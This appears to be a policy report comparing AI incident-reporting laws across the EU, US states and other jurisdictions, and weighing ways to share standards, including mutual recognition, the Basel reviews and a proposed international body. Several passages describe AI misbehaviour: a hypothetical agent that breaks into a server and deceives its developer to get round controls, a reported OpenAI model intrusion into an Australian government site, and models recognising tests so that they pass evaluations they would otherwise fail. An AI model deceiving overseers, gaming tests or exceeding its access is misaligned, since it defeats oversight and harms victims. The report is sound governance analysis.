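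The EU's safety chapter treats cyberattacks as a type of serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory must report one to the AI Office, and where applicable to national authorities, within five days of learning that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the breach is enough to require a report. The initial report includes the dates, the harm, who suffered it, the chain of events and what the company has done in response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

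California, New York and Illinois require no report, because all three use SB 53's definition of an incident and nobody was hurt. They would require one if the agent had also deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The table gives the deadlines for the initial report in both cases, assuming the company learns everything at 9 a.m. on 1 March.

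| Who the company must tell | Break-in only | Break-in with deception of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 6 March | 6 March |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | No duty | 4 March |
| Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | No duty | 4 March |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No duty | 16 March |
| South Korea's science ministry | No date set in Article 32 | No date set in Article 32 |
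| The firm that owns the server | No duty under these rules | No duty under these rules |

If the smaller model had broken in, only the EU deadline would apply, even with the deception. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but do not require it, and New York's law does neither.

The company might still contest the European deadline. The chapter's glossary does not define a "serious" breach, so the company could argue that copying a few files is too minor to count. It is also unsettled whether the AI Act covers tests of unreleased models, which would matter if the agent had escaped during one. A company that had not signed the code would have to report a serious incident without undue delay, but the five-day limit would not apply to it directly.

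As the last row of the table shows, none of these rules makes the developer tell the victim, although data protection laws might if the files contained personal information. Australia was in this position after OpenAI's model broke into its government website. Under a European deadline, OpenAI would have informed officials in Brussels, not Canberra. Australia's planned duty to notify the government rapidly would help Australia, but not a victim in a country without such a rule.

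The American laws can require faster reporting when an incident is more dangerous. If the agent had interfered with hospital equipment and put patients in imminent danger, the company would have to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The EU chapter's shortest deadline is two days, and it applies only to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Which differences matter?

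Some differences only create administrative work. New York requires a disclosure statement every two years and Illinois requires one every year, both with details of the company's owners. 김 reported in November that New York had already begun registering companies. Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments. California requires developers to keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years, while EU signatories keep their technical documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on sale.

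A company can comply with all of these rules by following the strictest one in each case. It could keep everything for ten years, write one incident report with the detail the EU requires, and send it to every authority within 72 hours. If this took five people who each cost $200,000 a year, the company in the example would spend $1 million a year, or 0.05% of its revenue.

Different deadlines can also matter to the public if an agent is still active. In the deception example, California's officials might hear about the incident 12 days after New York's. The delay could be shorter, because New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies.

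Other differences leave a risk with no legal safeguard. Of the jurisdictions in the first table, only the EU imposes safety duties for the smaller model, and only because the company sells it there. A developer that stayed out of the EU market could release an equally dangerous model in California, New York and South Korea with no legal duty to assess it.

The worst gap is probably in the reporting of stolen model weights. The three state laws require a report only if the theft leads to death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, so an American state might never hear about the theft of a model that its own law classes as a potential source of catastrophe. The EU chapter treats the theft itself as a serious cybersecurity breach and sets a five-day deadline for reporting it. Officials need to know about a theft before anyone uses the model to cause harm, because nobody can reliably recover every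 copy of a stolen file.

The EU is also the only one of these governments that requires frontier developers to manage the risk of large-scale manipulation. If a model ran a campaign to mislead voters, the state laws on frontier AI wouldn't apply unless the campaign caused deaths, serious injuries or damage on the scale those laws specify. Election or fraud laws might apply, but generally only after the campaign had begun.

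CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law, but this is less clear for a model that a company never sells. California's duties extend to a large developer's internal use of its own frontier models. The EU's duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market, so they may not cover a model that stays inside the company for good. Developers often use their strongest models themselves before anyone else can, so European legislators should consider copying California's rule.

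The penalties differ enough to affect how seriously a company takes these duties. The company in the example, with $2 billion in revenue, could be fined up to $60 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a first violation in each of the three states. If it expected the authorities to find out about an incident anyway, but feared that reporting it would lose it a $20 million contract, it would have a financial reason to stay silent in California but not in the EU.

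## How can countries share standards without having the same laws?

In the break-in example, one company has to report the same event to officials in Brussels, New York, Illinois and California by three different dates. Governments could spare it most of that work without passing identical laws. They could agree on what a report contains, or accept a report already filed elsewhere, and each could still set its own penalties. Officials and companies often call this interoperability. Governments already have several ways to do it, and those that save companies the most work also require the most trust between governments.

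### Standards that a law can refer to

A technical standard is a document in which experts set out an agreed way of doing something. It has no legal force until a law or contract refers to it. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #12* (2024) explains that a company following the standard has an AI policy, objectives that fit the policy, and a process for assessing and treating risks. An outside auditor can certify the company, and the certificate means the same thing to customers in any country.

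The EU gives standards a strong legal role. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's official journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the matching requirement of the AI Act. As with the code for general-purpose models, a company may use another method if it can show that the method also meets the requirement. The EU did not list ISO/IEC 42001, largely because it addresses risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of the people an AI system affects.

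California refers to standards much more loosely. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe its approach to building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into its framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law names no standard, so a developer that had adopted very little could probably comply by explaining its approach.

Each country decides which standards to cite, how much weight to give them and what happens to a company that ignores them. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base their technical regulations on international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the country's aims. These rules cover goods, so they clearly apply to a medical device containing AI, but it is much less clear whether they apply to a chatbot running on a server abroad.

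An auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001 without testing how any of its models behave. A similar weakness probably limited certification in the chemical industry.

### Tables that match one framework to another

Some governments publish tables, known as crosswalks, that show which parts of one framework correspond to parts of another. NIST has matched its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, with ISO/IEC 42001, and has worked with Singapore and Japan on similar tables for their national guidance. A company that has implemented one framework can use the table to see what remains to be done for the other. Crosswalks are not binding, so either government can still change its own framework, though the table will then be out of date.

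These tables work best when the texts share a vocabulary. Freshfields notes that the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 all follow the OECD's definition of an AI system. But the tables can make texts look more alike than they are. As it stood in 2024, the AI Act required companies to ensure that the people operating AI systems for them understood the systems and their possible harms. ISO/IEC 42001 requires only that staff have the skills to achieve the intended results. The G7 code of conduct encourages companies to support digital literacy among the general public, and the OECD's principle on literacy is addressed to governments. A crosswalk would probably put all four provisions in one row, although a company could satisfy one and fail another. Freshfields concludes that the voluntary frameworks are a good starting point for complying with the Act but will often not be enough.

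### One form for everybody

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as reducing risks throughout a model's life and publishing their risk management policies. In February 2025 the OECD launched an online form with questions about how companies carry out the code. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare them directly. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had already agreed to complete the form by 15 April. Filling it in is voluntary, and each government decides whether to use the answers.

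The Hiroshima form arrived when companies were already complaining about too many voluntary reports. They were publishing safety frameworks for the Seoul commitments while the EU was drafting its code of practice. At the Paris AI summit that month, Peter Sarlin, co-founder of Silo AI, said voluntary commitments could bridge the gap to legislation but added "yet another complexity" for practitioners (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). Sara Hooker of Cohere said her company's report under the Seoul commitments concentrated on privacy, security and multilingual use, while others dealt with "more sci fi, long-term risks". She wished policymakers luck in reconciling them, and thought the Hiroshima form was interesting because it standardised some of the questions.

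Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface complained instead that the reports were full of phrases like "we may decide". A common form deals with Hooker's problem better than with Soder's. If every company is asked the same question, readers can see who avoided it, but "we may decide" is still an acceptable answer and nobody checks whether it is true. The form also reduces companies' work only if governments accept it in place of their own paperwork, and otherwise adds to it.

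### Testing the same model together

Ten governments, including the EU, launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, looking at its academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises tested AI agents.

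Using the same test method can matter more than using the same threshold. Suppose two countries both restrict models that score above 50% on a test of a dangerous task, and a model has a 20% chance of completing the task on each attempt. If one country's institute allows a single attempt, it will record a success rate of 20%. If the other country's institute allows five independent attempts and counts any success, it will record 67%, because the chance of failing all five is 0.8^5, or 33%. The model would be restricted only in the second country, even though the two countries' laws are identical.

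Governments that test a model together can still decide separately what to do with the result. One country might block the model, another might ask for more safeguards, and a third might have no power to do either.

### Accepting another government's rules or tests

SB 53's equivalence clause applies only to incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. If a developer tells the office that it intends to follow the federal text, California treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules for as long as it follows that text. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal text stops being equivalent.

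Because the clause includes guidance documents, California could accept a federal standard that is not legally binding. A developer that chose to follow that standard and then departed from it would break Californian law. This is an unusual way to give a voluntary standard legal force, because it binds only the companies that choose it, and the rest stay under the state's own rule.

The clause doesn't cover foreign rules, so a company that had already sent a full report to the EU's AI Office would still have to send California a separate one. California could fix this by adding a few words to the clause, since it already accepts federal rules that don't require any report to the state. But its officials would then need some way to learn what the AI Office had received.

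Under a mutual recognition agreement, one jurisdiction accepts tests or approvals made under another's rules. The US and the EU, for example, accept many of each other's inspections of drug factories, so one inspection can serve both, although each still decides for itself which drugs to approve. The EU's AI Act similarly allows assessment bodies in other countries to assess high-risk systems if those countries have an agreement with the EU. Governments don't yet seem to have an agreement of this kind for evaluating frontier models.

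### Bank capital rules with no treaty

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU. It agrees on minimum standards for matters such as how much capital banks must hold against losses. No treaty makes the standards binding. Each member writes them into its own law and may set stricter rules.

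Since 2012 the committee has sent teams from other member countries to compare each member's rules with the agreed text, and it publishes a grade for each member. In December 2014 it graded the US rules "largely compliant" and the EU's "materially non-compliant". Several countries have amended their rules during a review, which suggests that they care about the grade.

Identical rules can produce different results. In a study published in 2013, the Basel Committee asked banks to calculate their capital requirements for the same imaginary portfolios, and some banks' figures were more than twice as high as others'. Much of the variation came from supervisors' choices and the banks' own risk models. AI safety institutes could run a similar exercise by all periodically testing the same model and publishing their scores, which would show whose tests were unusually lenient.

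The Basel system has two weaknesses that AI governance could easily share. First, members can delay adopting the rules. The EU and the United Kingdom have both postponed parts of the latest package, citing the risk of moving ahead of the United States. Second, members decide which banks must follow the full rules. American regulators had eased the rules for mid-sized banks such as Silicon Valley Bank, whose failure in March 2023 caused alarm far beyond the US. Similarly, a country's compute threshold could exempt an efficient but dangerous model from AI rules, and the effects could reach other countries.

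### Car parts that one country approves for many

The 1958 UN vehicle agreement is firmer, because members that apply the same regulation have to accept each other's approvals under it. Members choose which of the agreement's more than 150 regulations to apply. If Germany and Japan both apply the regulation on a type of brake, and the German authority approves a manufacturer's design, Japan must accept it without testing it again. A country that doesn't apply the brake regulation has no duties under it. If a member finds that approved products don't meet the regulation, it tells the authority that approved them and can stop their sale at home until the problem is fixed.

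The United States isn't a party. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator checks them afterwards. The US did join a separate agreement in 1998, which produces common technical rules without requiring members to accept foreign approvals. Countries with quite different legal systems can therefore share the content of a rule even when they can't agree on who should check compliance.

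A similar agreement for AI might have one regulation on biological weapons tests, another on securing model weights and a third on incident reports. Australia has announced duties in all three areas but has few specialists, so it could apply all three regulations and accept British test results. Korea could start with incident reports.

When countries accept each other's test results, a product designed to cheat one country's tests can be sold in all of them. The EU accepts one member's vehicle approvals throughout its market, and Volkswagen's diesel cars had European approval while their software detected official tests and cut emissions only during them. The fraud came to light in the United States in 2015, after researchers there measured emissions on the road and Californian and federal regulators pursued the discrepancy. This is a concern for AI too, because frontier models can sometimes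 recognise that they are being tested. If 30 countries accepted one institute's result, a model would have to behave well in only one set of tests. It would be safer if a second institute repeated some of the tests in a different way.

Cars also change slowly enough for an approval to last for years, but a developer may update an AI model every few weeks. Countries would therefore do better to accept each other's AI test evidence, marked with the date and model version, than lasting approvals.

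### When is a common rule worth having?

Wallace Oates set out economists' standard answer for federal states in 1972. Each place should choose its own policy when the effects stay within it, because people's needs and preferences differ, but places that choose alone will do too little when the effects spill over to others.

Suppose that strict testing of frontier models costs a country 10, reduces its own expected losses by 6 and reduces a second country's losses by 8, and that the same is true for the second country. A country that tests alone is worse off by 4, so it doesn't test. If both test, each pays 10 and gains 14, so both are better off by 4, but they need an agreement to do this.

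A rule that a doctor must check every diagnosis an AI system makes would also cost each country 10. It would be worth 14 in a country with plenty of doctors, but only 6 in a country where patients would wait months for the check. It would affect nobody abroad. If both countries had to adopt the rule, the first would gain 4 and the second would lose 4, for a total gain of zero. If each country decided for itself, only the first would adopt it, and the total gain would be 4.

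Differences between rules also cost companies money, even when the harm stays within one country. Frederico Costa of Amazon Web Services argued in the speech 심 reported that the largest cost often comes from fragmentation rather than any one country's rules, because companies have to rebuild the same service slightly differently for each market. He wants countries to base their rules on international standards so that companies can reuse their compliance work. For the diagnosis rule, countries could share a vocabulary and a reporting format while still disagreeing about whether a doctor must check the diagnosis.

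Applying this to AI gives a rough division of labour:

| Matter | Does the harm cross borders? | Worth sharing | Best left to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of frontier models | Yes | Test methods, number of attempts, evidence | Which results should stop a release |
| Incident reports | Often | The form, the definitions, a duty to tell affected countries | Which office receives reports, and whether they can be used against the company |
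| Penalties | Indirectly | Perhaps a minimum | The amount, the type and the court |
| AI in hospitals, banks and schools | Mostly not | Vocabulary and optional standards | The rules themselves |

Countries have the strongest reason to share standards for evaluation. A model that OpenAI was training broke into an Australian government website, so Australia had an interest in tests that its law did not govern.

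Incident reports are probably the easiest place to start, because countries can use the same form without agreeing on which incidents count as serious. Each country's authority would apply its own threshold to a company's answers. The form should also ask where the victims are, so that officials can warn the countries affected.

Whether countries should share penalties is harder to decide. They have good reasons to set their own, because courts and legal traditions differ so much. But if one country fines a developer about $20,000 for neglecting a model that could cause damage in fifty, its leniency puts the others at risk. A shared minimum penalty would make economic sense, though few legislatures are likely to accept one. Publishing the penalties each country actually imposes would be more realistic and could embarrass the most lenient.

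The use of AI in hospitals and banks is mostly a matter for national regulators, with exceptions such as trading systems that could disrupt markets in several countries at once.

### Where shared standards can fail

A country can copy good rules but hire nobody to enforce them. The Basel reviews deal mainly with the text of the rules, so a similar review for AI would miss weak enforcement unless it also counted what regulators had done, such as how many models they had tested and how often they had followed up on incidents. Mutual recognition makes the problem worse, because a weak authority's approval would be valid in every participating country.

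A developer gains little by moving its head office to a country with weaker rules if stricter countries regulate models sold in their markets regardless of where the developer is based, as the EU does. It could gain more by training a model in a country without rules and using it only there, since rules tied to sales may not cover that model. But complying with safety rules costs a developer little compared with chips, electricity and staff, so the rules are unlikely to decide where it trains. The greater risk is that governments weaken their rules because they expect companies to leave.

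Secrecy can make it hard for countries to share test results, which may contain trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. SB 53 exempts incident reports and companies' summaries of internal risk from California's public records law. According to AGORA's text, state officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies after strongly considering the risks to security and trade secrets, but the list doesn't include foreign governments. A country that accepts a test result without seeing the evidence is mostly relying on trust. Bank supervisors have a partial answer. Those who oversee the same international bank meet in groups called supervisory colleges and share confidential information under agreed terms. Safety institutes could form similar groups for each large developer.

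Governments that see frontier AI as a strategic asset in their rivalry with other states may not let outsiders examine it at all. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to block all foreign nationals from two models, the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for foreign safety testers.

### The call for an international body

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, as well as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Four days later, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026) counted 26 countries.

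The signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make expertise available in every region. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

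*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA publishes safety standards that are mostly advisory, and under separate binding agreements its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The advisory role would transfer to AI fairly easily. Inspection would be harder, because inspectors can measure uranium to find out whether any is missing, while anyone with access to a model can copy it and leave the original in place. Inspectors might have to track large computing clusters instead, which would miss models that need less computing power.

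The appeal is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Poland were not among the original signatories. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said that the EU and the US could act immediately by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right about the speed, but enforcement by the EU and the US wouldn't give Kenya or Singapore access to test results. Governments could enforce existing laws while they negotiate an agreement.

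The Trump administration rejected the idea within days. On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France convened it, although it hadn't signed the appeal (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", the administration's new name for AI. He supported international dialogue, but said that Americans' representatives would make laws for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone to the UN to ask for oversight (Roytburg's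 *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026)).

Kratsios's position rules out a global regulator but is compatible with most of the devices above, which all assume that each country makes its own laws. The US belongs to the Basel Committee and helped found the network of safety institutes. An AI body that published test methods and reviewed members' rules would resemble the Basel Committee much more than a world government. President Trump might still oppose it. He said at a summit in Shenzhen in November that he opposed anything that could control or hold back the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

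Where the body sits could matter as much as what it does. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, would prefer it to be inside the UN but is open to other options, so that nobody rejects it only because of the UN link. Støre would also like the G7 and the G20 to take up the subject, because they are more focused (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). China does not oppose international oversight but wants it within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Putting the body outside the UN to win US support could therefore lose China's, and China isn't a member of the G7.

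### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and China have a much narrower agreement. Their official talks on AI resumed in May 2026, the first since 2024, EdexLive reported. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither government has to change its law, adopt a standard or let anyone inspect a model.

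The channel could still be valuable. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and Washington would need a quick and credible way to explain what had happened. The researcher Christopher LaRoche describes roughly this case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

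But the American and Chinese governments have not said which incidents call for a message or what it should contain, as Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. Earlier agreements between rivals were more precise. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of certain ballistic missile launches, so both sides knew when a missing notice was a breach. A shared incident form would help here too, because American and Chinese officials could use it without agreeing on anything else about AI.

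Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he instead announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
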